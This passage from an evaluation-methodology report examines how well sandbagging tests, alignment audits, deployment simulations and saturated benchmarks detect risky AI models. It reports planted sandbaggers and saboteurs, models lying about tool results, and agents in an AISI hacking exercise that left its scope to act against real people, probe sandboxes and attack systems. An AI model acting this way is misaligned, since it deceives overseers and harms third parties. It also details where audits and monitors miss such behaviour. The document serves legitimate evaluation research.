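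The small number of models is an even bigger limitation. Ranking five models at random would produce an AUC of 0.33 or less 40% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from ten models across two games and one team of testers.

The testers still had a strong tendency to suspect too many models. Their credences averaged 79% in phase one and 76% in phase two, equivalent to expecting about four sandbaggers among the five models. Their one correct answer in phase one, Oak, was partly luck. They were most confident, at 92%, that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, where it wasn't, and less confident, at 75%, about the hacking challenges, where it was.

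An easier trial game, with five other models, had gone much better, and on its own would have made the institute's methods look excellent. The testers put the probability of sandbagging at 91% and 49% for the two sandbaggers, and at 15%, 15% and 30% for the benign models. These estimates have an AUC of 1 and a Brier score of 0.08. A threshold of 40% would have sorted all five models correctly, but the testers still didn't meet the conditions for winning, because 49% was well short of the required 90%. The benign models in this game had no planted habits, and one sandbagger made obviously deliberate mistakes.

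### Restoring ability without detecting that it was hidden

The most useful method in phase two was to train a model on one correct answer. The testers picked a task that the suspected model struggled with, took a stronger model's successful attempt, and trained the suspected model on it many times. They then reran the whole evaluation. A model that already has the ability should improve a lot, while a weaker model should learn little from one example.

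This restored Cedar's full performance. The testers had no time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 for the password. So the method can bring out a hidden ability and still give a poor estimate of how much ability was hidden.

Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, which kept the testers suspicious of it, and the comparison model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. A gain of that size might mean a model had been sandbagging, or just that earlier prompts hadn't brought out its full ability.

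Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish elicitation from detection. Elicitation succeeds if no model ends up performing below its ability, so improving a benign model does no harm. Detection also requires telling the two kinds of model apart. A developer that wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack mainly needs elicitation, which also corrects for poor prompts and missing tools. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into this kind of training for dangerous capability evaluations.

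Detecting that a model hides its abilities would still be valuable, because hiding them is a warning sign about the model's behaviour and also makes its scores wrong. Detection would also help evaluators check whether their elicitation had worked.

The training method has several weaknesses:

- It needs a correct example of the task being tested. Training Oak on other kinds of task did nothing for its hacking score, and for open-ended research there may be no model answer to copy.
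- It can teach the test. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so most models reached nearly 100% after training, probably by repeating the winning moves from the example.
- It may work less well on a model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. Such a model could perform well during training and go on underperforming elsewhere.

### Tests with a known false alarm rate

Most sandbagging studies have too few clean models to measure false alarms. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) included 171 clean models. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. A student who fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if the total score looks normal. Looking for such patterns can also pick out a model that holds back on part of a test.

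The researchers used a benchmark of harmful requests, so their results are evidence about behaviour rather than dangerous capability. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made the models look safer than usual. They set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of the ordinary models.

When the models were instructed to hold back on only some of the questions, the check caught at least 80% of cases. At that rate, a flag multiplies the odds of sandbagging by at least 8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.22 or less. When the models held back on every question, the check caught only 18%, 20% or 70% of cases, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction. At 18%, a flag multiplies the odds by 1.8 and a pass multiplies them by 0.91, so neither result changes the odds much.

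The likely reason is that a model that is cautious throughout gives the same pattern of answers as one that is cautious by nature. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest comparing a model's current results with its past ones. This could reveal changes in a developer's older model, but a newly trained model has no past results to compare against.

A simpler approach is to ask the model. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several of the institute's planted models, and some clean ones, eleven yes/no questions about sandbagging. Clean Llama 3.3 70B, which the institute had used to make Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on three. In one of these, it confessed to sandbagging on hacking challenges when it has tools, which is what Oak does. A smaller clean Llama model falsely confessed on six, while three clean models from other families made no false confessions. A confession from Oak would therefore be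 weak evidence unless the tester also knew how a clean Llama model answers the same question.

### AuditBench counts finds but not false alarms

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is another public set of planted models, much larger than the institute's. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admit to these behaviours when asked.

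An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden problem. An attempt succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Over 16 attempts per model, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model and 58.0% of the time with the best of the extra tools. That tool had another AI model write many varied text openings for the investigated model to continue.

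AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't measure false alarms. The agent knows there is something to find and has to submit ten guesses, so it would presumably submit ten about a clean model too. If a developer counted any guess as a flag, the false alarm rate would be 100%. The 35.5% and 58.0% figures aren't sensitivities in the usual sense either, because the agent has to name the behaviour, which is harder than saying that something is wrong.

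AuditBench's lack of clean models matters because some tools produce false leads. One tool altered a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and models then often admitted to problems they didn't have. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. A version of AuditBench that measured how well the agent tells models with hidden problems from clean ones would add clean models, let the agent answer that it had found nothing, and ask for a probability.

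Clean models would also help researchers check the planted ones. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened thirteen smaller AuditBench models against preregistered criteria before using them. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of a clean model from the same family by at least 20 percentage points, after allowing for chance. Without such a check, an auditor who correctly finds nothing in a model whose planting failed would be counted as having missed a problem.

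Planting a hidden problem in a model can also leave accidental clues. In an early version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data caused some models to continue past their answers and write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, then corrected the data and retrained the affected models. An auditor might have learned to recognise models with planted problems from these extra replies without discovering what the problems were.

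### Anthropic's audits of its own planted models

Anthropic has run blinded tests of its pre-release audits, which look for bad behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an experienced auditor five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and the auditor then had two hours to review the results.

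The auditor classified all five models correctly, with credences above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. By the same calculation as before, this gives an AUC of 1 and a Brier score of at most about 0.10. But the saboteurs didn't try to hide what they were doing, and a random ranking of these five models would put every saboteur above every benign model one time in ten.

The automated agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually spotted sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it averaged thousands of scores and wrote an overall summary. A model that does something terrible once in a hundred tries is hard to find from its average score. The other two saboteurs had average scores similar to those of the benign models, and the auditor caught them by reading the most suspicious conversations.

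The result also depended on the choice of benign models. Both misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Claude models. If the researchers had used the released Sonnet 4.5 instead, the automated scores would have easily separated all three saboteurs from it. But that test would have been less demanding, because the scores might have reflected general side effects of the extra training rather than sabotage.

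In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted four such exercises. Its audits caught the models with planted problems in the earlier exercises but missed the one in the latest. That model put flaws into code only under conditions the audit didn't create. Anthropic's separate monitoring of models at work detected the behaviour. The company concluded that its audits may miss problems that appear rarely, or never, in the situations it tests.

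One of the earlier exercises used four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had become subtly misaligned through realistic variants of Anthropic's normal training. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than their matching baselines, which would happen by chance one time in 16. A short manual review found highly concerning deception in all four, but also found less severe concerning behaviour in all four baselines. So although the audit ranked each pair correctly, a rule of flagging any model with concerning behaviour would have flagged all eight.

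### Do planted problems resemble natural ones?

Planted problems may be unusually hard to find. The institute's sandbaggers didn't have to work out when or how to underperform, because their makers had trained the habit into them. A model that developed the habit by itself might have to reason about it, and evaluators could read that reasoning. Cedar and Oak may also have had no internal representation of themselves as deceivers, which would make them harder to catch with probes or questions. Their makers also chose the models and tasks in order to beat the testers, and ordinary training involves no such selection.

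But planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model, while a natural problem may be more spread out. A model with a password may also regain its full performance more easily than one that is pursuing a goal. Testers in these exercises know that some models have planted problems, so they look harder than they might at an ordinary release. This probably raises sensitivity, but it may also explain why the institute's testers suspected so many benign models.

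AuditBench provides some evidence on how much the method of planting matters, because it planted the same 14 behaviours in several ways. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool overall, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on some kinds, but on the hardest kind no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind is most like a natural problem, so we can't assume that the sensitivity measured on planted models, or even the ranking of the tools, would be the same on real ones.

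Failures on planted models are therefore more informative than successes. Missing a planted model shows that at least one possible kind of faulty model can get past the audit, though that kind may never arise in practice, while catching one shows only that the audit can catch models planted in a similar way. The most relevant successes are probably those on the four Sonnet 4 models, since their training was the closest to how a real problem might develop.

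A little evidence also comes from problems that nobody planted. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught, and suspected that similar behaviour remained undiscovered. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was over how sensitive the assessment was. The assessment misses some natural problems, but we can't tell what share because nobody knows how many there are.

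## Do tests before release predict how models behave after it?

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often its new models would misbehave with how often they did after release. The forecasts cover misbehaviour in ordinary use, such as inventing facts or writing abusive content, not dangerous capability. They are relevant here because OpenAI checked them against outcomes, which is very hard to do for capability evaluations.

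### How to simulate a deployment

Most safety tests use prompts that people wrote for the purpose or chose because they had caused trouble before. Such prompts are good for stress-testing a model, but they can't show how often it will misbehave with ordinary users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real conversations instead:

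1. They pick users' messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Another AI model, the grader, follows fixed instructions to label each reply for each category of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that category.
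5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real conversations.

Using one grader throughout makes the comparison fair, but it also hides any mistakes that the grader makes both before and after release.

The study covers four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and about 1.3 million real conversations, more than half of them with GPT-5.4. The conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data, with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content or harmful treatment of users, and most of the other nine cover dishonesty or poor conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

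The analyses of the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It revised them on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. The revised forecasts are the main ones, and the team made them when the model was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How close were the forecasts?

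Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
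| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools (misreporting or inventing their results) would triple. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. It implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate more than tripled.

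To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The rates in these replies should have matched the real ones, but in the worst categories they were still far off. The errors therefore came mostly from the simulated environment, which generated replies and ran tools somewhat differently from the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the real environment exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

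#### Was it better than assuming no change?

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts would beat the assumption that every rate stays at the previous model's level. The results didn't support it. By a version of the logarithmic score, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It gained less on lying about tools than it lost on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

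An earlier version of the analysis looked better, with a p-value of 0.20. The team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This error made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine steadier ones. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, and a large forecast change isn't a reliable sign of a real one, as calculator hacking shows.

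The simulation did better in the registered comparison with adversarially chosen prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. Its rates were closer to the outcomes in six of the nine categories these prompts cover (p = 0.047). But the team corrected an error in the prompt calculations after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat this result as confirmatory.

### Common misbehaviours and worse models

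The correlation of 0.91 mostly reflects which misbehaviours are common. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and the gap was even larger for GPT-5.2. Any method that picks up such differences will get a high correlation, even if it is poor at telling worse models from better ones.

Across the 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates published for GPT-5.4, again on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.2's rates, used unchanged as forecasts, have a correlation of 0.87. Yet those forecasts can't separate the two models, because they give both the same rates. The high correlation makes them seem to discriminate when they don't, as pooling cyber and biology risks did earlier.

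To measure how well each method tells models apart, Williams and colleagues tested whether it could identify the worse of two models in a given category of harmful content. They used nine categories and three pairs of successive models, which gave 27 comparisons. The table shows how many each method got right.

| Method | Rate changed at least 1.5-fold (13 comparisons) | Rate changed less (14) | All 27 |
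|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Adversarially chosen prompts | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The simulation beat the other method only on large changes. On small changes, both methods did little better than chance, though mistakes there also matter less. Overall, the simulation ordered 74% of the pairs correctly, a figure that can be read much like an AUC.

The score of 7 out of 13 slightly understates how well the adversarial prompts did. Three of the six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts. If ties count as half, the score is 8.5 out of 13. The 13 comparisons come from only three pairs of models, so they are weaker evidence than 13 separate releases would be.

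One likely reason the simulation was better at ordering models than at predicting their rates is that a steady bias affects both models and cancels out when they are compared. For hateful content, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. The simulation underestimated both rates but correctly predicted the increase. Evaluator C's risk estimates had the same fault in a more extreme form.

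These comparisons were also difficult because the models are closely related. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, though some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment. Still, ordering such similar models correctly three times out of four is more impressive than separating a 2026 model from a 2023 one.

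### Repeating the test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with users' consent. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared each model's rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with its real rates.

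The correlation was 0.65 when all categories and models were pooled. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is a wide margin. As before, though, pooled figures mainly measure whether the method identifies which misbehaviours are common.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, first by their WildChat rates and then by their real rates. Across 18 categories, the average rank correlation was 0.57, which would almost never happen by chance (p = 0.00002). Five models make ten pairs, and a rank correlation of 0.6 means that three of those pairs are in the wrong order. Williams and colleagues got a similar result with three of the models, where WildChat correctly identified the worse of two models 64% of the time. Old public conversations therefore help somewhat to predict which models are worse, but a developer who relied on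 them to choose between two similar models would often choose wrongly.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for the misbehaviours most closely tied to autonomous work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have completed a task. Errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as those in the rest. WildChat's conversations are probably too simple to predict these misbehaviours. About two thirds of the sample had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

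#### Autonomous work and rare disasters

Autonomous work is hard to test before release, even with private data. An AI agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had no extra help, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. The result shows that the simulation can be realistic, which is necessary for good forecasts of how a new agent will behave, but the test didn't compare such forecasts with outcomes.

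A more basic limit is that simulations can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Users of an improved model may also ask for things that nobody asked of the old one. For both reasons, a reassuring simulation of ordinary use is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do with the model.

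### Two rankings that almost match

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using a judge model that flagged responses as misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

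The agreement between the two methods is surprising, because one uses mostly short, harmless chats and the other uses elaborate invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is correct. Ordinary chats may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up, following instructions badly or agreeing to too much. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would show little about rare, serious misbehaviour.

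The general quality explanation seems at least as likely. Zhu found that a single general factor accounts for most of what ordinary capability benchmarks have in common. Both rankings also show a similar trend over time, so ranking the models by release date might match each of them fairly well. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could compare the two rankings among models of similar age and general ability, or compare WildChat with only the most serious of Petri's findings.

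Whichever is right, the 0.97 measures agreement between two tests, which may both miss the same problems. The earlier 0.57 came from comparing a test with real use.

### Did earlier tests single out Claude Mythos 5?

Another way to check a test is to see whether a model involved in a serious incident had looked worse than others beforehand. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in ten of the runs took actions outside the exercise, on the live internet, against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined.

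If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this, a gap as large as nine in 43 against one in 35 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The incident also shows how the agent behaved under unusual conditions, not in public use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident.

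Anthropic's tests before release barely distinguished Mythos 5 from its other models. In a post about a separate set of incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that it trained two versions of the model, one with some extra training in respecting boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and its scores were comparable to those of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released this version because employees found it much more usable.

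Anthropic now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake. So the tests probably ranked the two versions correctly, but the difference was too small to act on. Anthropic writes that its audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The audits had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its rules.

#### Tests built after the incidents

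Anthropic then built simulated scenarios that reproduced parts of the incidents. One is a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the stated scope. Another is a set of coding tasks that a model can't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox (an isolated test environment). The table shows the share of runs in which each model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise or tried to leave the sandbox.

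| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Attempt to leave sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 scored far above every other model on the hacking exercise. The sandbox test clearly separates it from the newer models but not from the older ones, since Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did. The rank correlation between the two tests is exactly zero, although with eight models the true figure could be well above or below that.

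Mythos 5 didn't stand out in other tests that Anthropic built after the incidents. None of the eight models attacked in a scenario based on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The scenario could detect such behaviour, because an Opus model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs. On a test of biased reasoning, the tendency to explain away evidence that an action would do harm, Mythos 5 did better than seven older models and worse than three others.

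The results also depend on which models count as risky. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had also attacked real systems, during evaluations that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. If these two and Mythos 5 count as risky and the other five models in the table count as safe, the hacking exercise has an AUC of 7/15, or 0.47, which is no better than guessing, while the sandbox test has an AUC of 0.80. These labels are rough, since the "safe" models may never have faced the same conditions and neither test was run on the early version of Opus 4.6. But they show that the apparent success of the hacking exercise depends heavily on one model.

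In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with several models, adding more and more evidence that the person affected was real. With enough evidence, all seven models said, when asked, that continuing would cause real harm. Yet Mythos 5 continued in every run of this experiment and five other models often did, while Opus 5.5 never did. A test that only asked models whether continuing would cause real harm would have given Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 the same result.

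Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, so the difference in behaviour may not be entirely due to character. The replays also start partway through an attack that Mythos 5 had planned, so they show which models would continue that attack but not which would have started one.

#### The advantage of hindsight

A test designed after an incident will often single out the model involved too easily. Suppose researchers have eight models, one of which was involved in an incident, and try ten scenarios that measure nothing relevant. Each scenario has a one in eight chance of ranking that model worst, so there is a 74% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the researchers keep that scenario and drop the rest, their test will seem to identify the risky model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its scenarios this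 way, but it did design the hacking exercise to reproduce behaviour it had already seen from Mythos 5.

Training can cause the opposite problem. If a developer trains its next model on situations like a past incident and then tests it on similar ones, a good score may only mean that the model has learned to handle those situations. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training, and how one of them relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

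Such tests are more informative about models that had no part in their design. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it in new simulations prompted by the summer's incidents. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. This amounts to predicting that, in real work, Astra will overstep its instructions more often than the other two models. Checking the prediction would require comparable records of how all three behave in use, which OpenAI is best placed to collect.

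## Why do tests stop separating models as the models improve?

A test that separates one year's models well can separate the next year's poorly, because by then the best models all score near the maximum. Evaluators call this saturation. By 2026, it affected many of the tests that developers had used to argue that a model wasn't dangerous.

### How much can one question show?

Item response theory, the method from educational testing that researchers have also used to look for sandbagging, shows why a test weakens well before every score reaches 100%. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

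$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability. The question's difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which a model succeeds half the time. Its discrimination, $a$, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. This use of "discrimination" is narrower than the one in the rest of this report, because a question with a high $a$ separates more able models from less able ones whether or not the ability is dangerous.

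Suppose that two models differ slightly in ability. Their chances of success differ by that small gap times the slope of the curve, which is $aP(1-P)$. A single right-or-wrong answer also varies by luck, with a variance of $P(1-P)$. Squaring the slope and dividing by the variance gives the question's information about ability:

$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

A question that a model answers correctly half the time has a $P(1-P)$ of 0.25, and one that it answers correctly 98% of the time has a $P(1-P)$ of 0.0196, so the first gives about 13 times as much information. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table shows this for 100 equally difficult questions with $a = 1$.

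| Model's expected score | Information | Standard error of ability | Expected score of a model one unit more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.20 | 73% |
| 80% | 16 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.33 | 96% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.71 | 99.3% |

The gap in ability is the same in every row, but the better model answers about 23 more questions correctly in the first row and only about one more in the last. If both models took the test once, the better one would almost always score higher in the first row. In the last row, it would score higher 67% of the time and tie 20% of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.77. An evaluator would need almost 1,300 questions of the last row's difficulty to match the precision of 100 well-chosen ones.

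Questions that are too hard have the same fault, since a 2% chance of success carries as little information as a 98% chance. A developer who wants to know which side of a threshold a model is on therefore needs questions that a model at the threshold would get right about half the time. A model far above the threshold would then score close to 100%, which is useful because it shows that the model is past the threshold. Saturation is a problem when the questions are so far below the threshold in difficulty that safe and dangerous models both score close to 100%. When such a test is used to rule out dangerous capability, it flags every leading model.

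### METR runs short of long tasks

METR measures AI agents by their "time horizon", which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would take to complete it. The formula is nearly the one above, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR fits a separate slope for each model instead of each task.

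In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. None is longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is far longer than any task the model attempted. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

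When few tasks are hard enough, the result depends more on how analysts process the data. In a note on its statistical choices, METR (2026) tried several options on Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks cut this to just over seven hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. The same change shifted most other models' time horizons by 5% to 10%.

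In another check, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length than it would without them. If two models did equally well on long tasks, the one that failed a few trivial ones could therefore get the longer time horizon. Giving every model the same slope can reduce this problem, and it also predicted results on held-out tasks slightly better than METR's usual method.

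Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the estimates themselves. METR (2026) points out that models' results are correlated, which makes the error bars on a comparison a bit smaller. According to The Decoder, METR also thinks its tasks could still distinguish a *much* more capable model from the best public ones. METR has mostly lost the ability to detect small differences between the most capable models, or to show that a leading model falls short of some higher level. For example, a developer with a threshold at 40 hours would have no tasks of that length to show that the model fails them.

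### Biology tests that nearly every model passes

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most of the public sets. By June 2025, they scored clearly above the experts and close to the maximum on most of them. Of the three sets that developers used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test wasn't largely saturated. A researcher from SecureBio, which helped create that test, says in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that many biology evaluations are "pretty much saturated".

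Ho and Berg argue that low scores on these tests were good evidence of low risk, but that high scores are ambiguous. Some questions resemble a science quiz. Others ask a model to spot errors inserted into a public laboratory protocol, though an attacker could look up the correct version.

Saturation also makes it harder to compare models from different companies. Ho and Berg found that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's test, apart from the saturated public benchmarks. Developers' private tests may be harder, but a test run on only one company's models can't show whether they are riskier than other companies' models.

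The Virology Capabilities Test can still rank Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but the obvious threshold, expert performance, no longer separates them. The models scored 57% and 48%, near the middle of the scale, where questions should be most informative. Both scores are more than twice the experts' average of about 22%. A developer could choose a higher threshold, but nobody has established which score corresponds to real danger.

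An average score near 50% also doesn't guarantee that the individual questions are informative. METR found that, among tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the information about small differences between similar models would come from the tasks with mixed results.

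### Asking 16 members of staff

Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy evaluations, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees in its February 2026 risk report to judge whether the model could automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 49% would have given the same answer. A developer who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm needs to know whether the risk is above 1%, which these answers can't show. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

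Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard. But nobody followed up in the same way with the other eleven, who might have underrated the model, and a company that rechecks only the worrying answers will find mistakes in only one direction. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

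The survey's wording may also have affected the results. The introduction described the survey to employees as a main input in deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

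METR mainly doubts whether the employees are calibrated, because its earlier trials had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. A survey about one model also can't show whether their answers distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. Anthropic could learn more by asking the same people for percentages on several models, some well below the threshold, and checking whether the answers rise with the models' ability.

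### Can harder tasks and expert judgement take over?

Some evaluators now argue that fixed benchmarks can no longer set an upper limit on what a leading model can do. Setting that limit requires tasks that are relevant to the danger and that the model reliably fails, even with good tools. Evaluators can write harder tasks, but this takes more work as models improve. Having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and a new model might solve most of the tasks before the set was finished.

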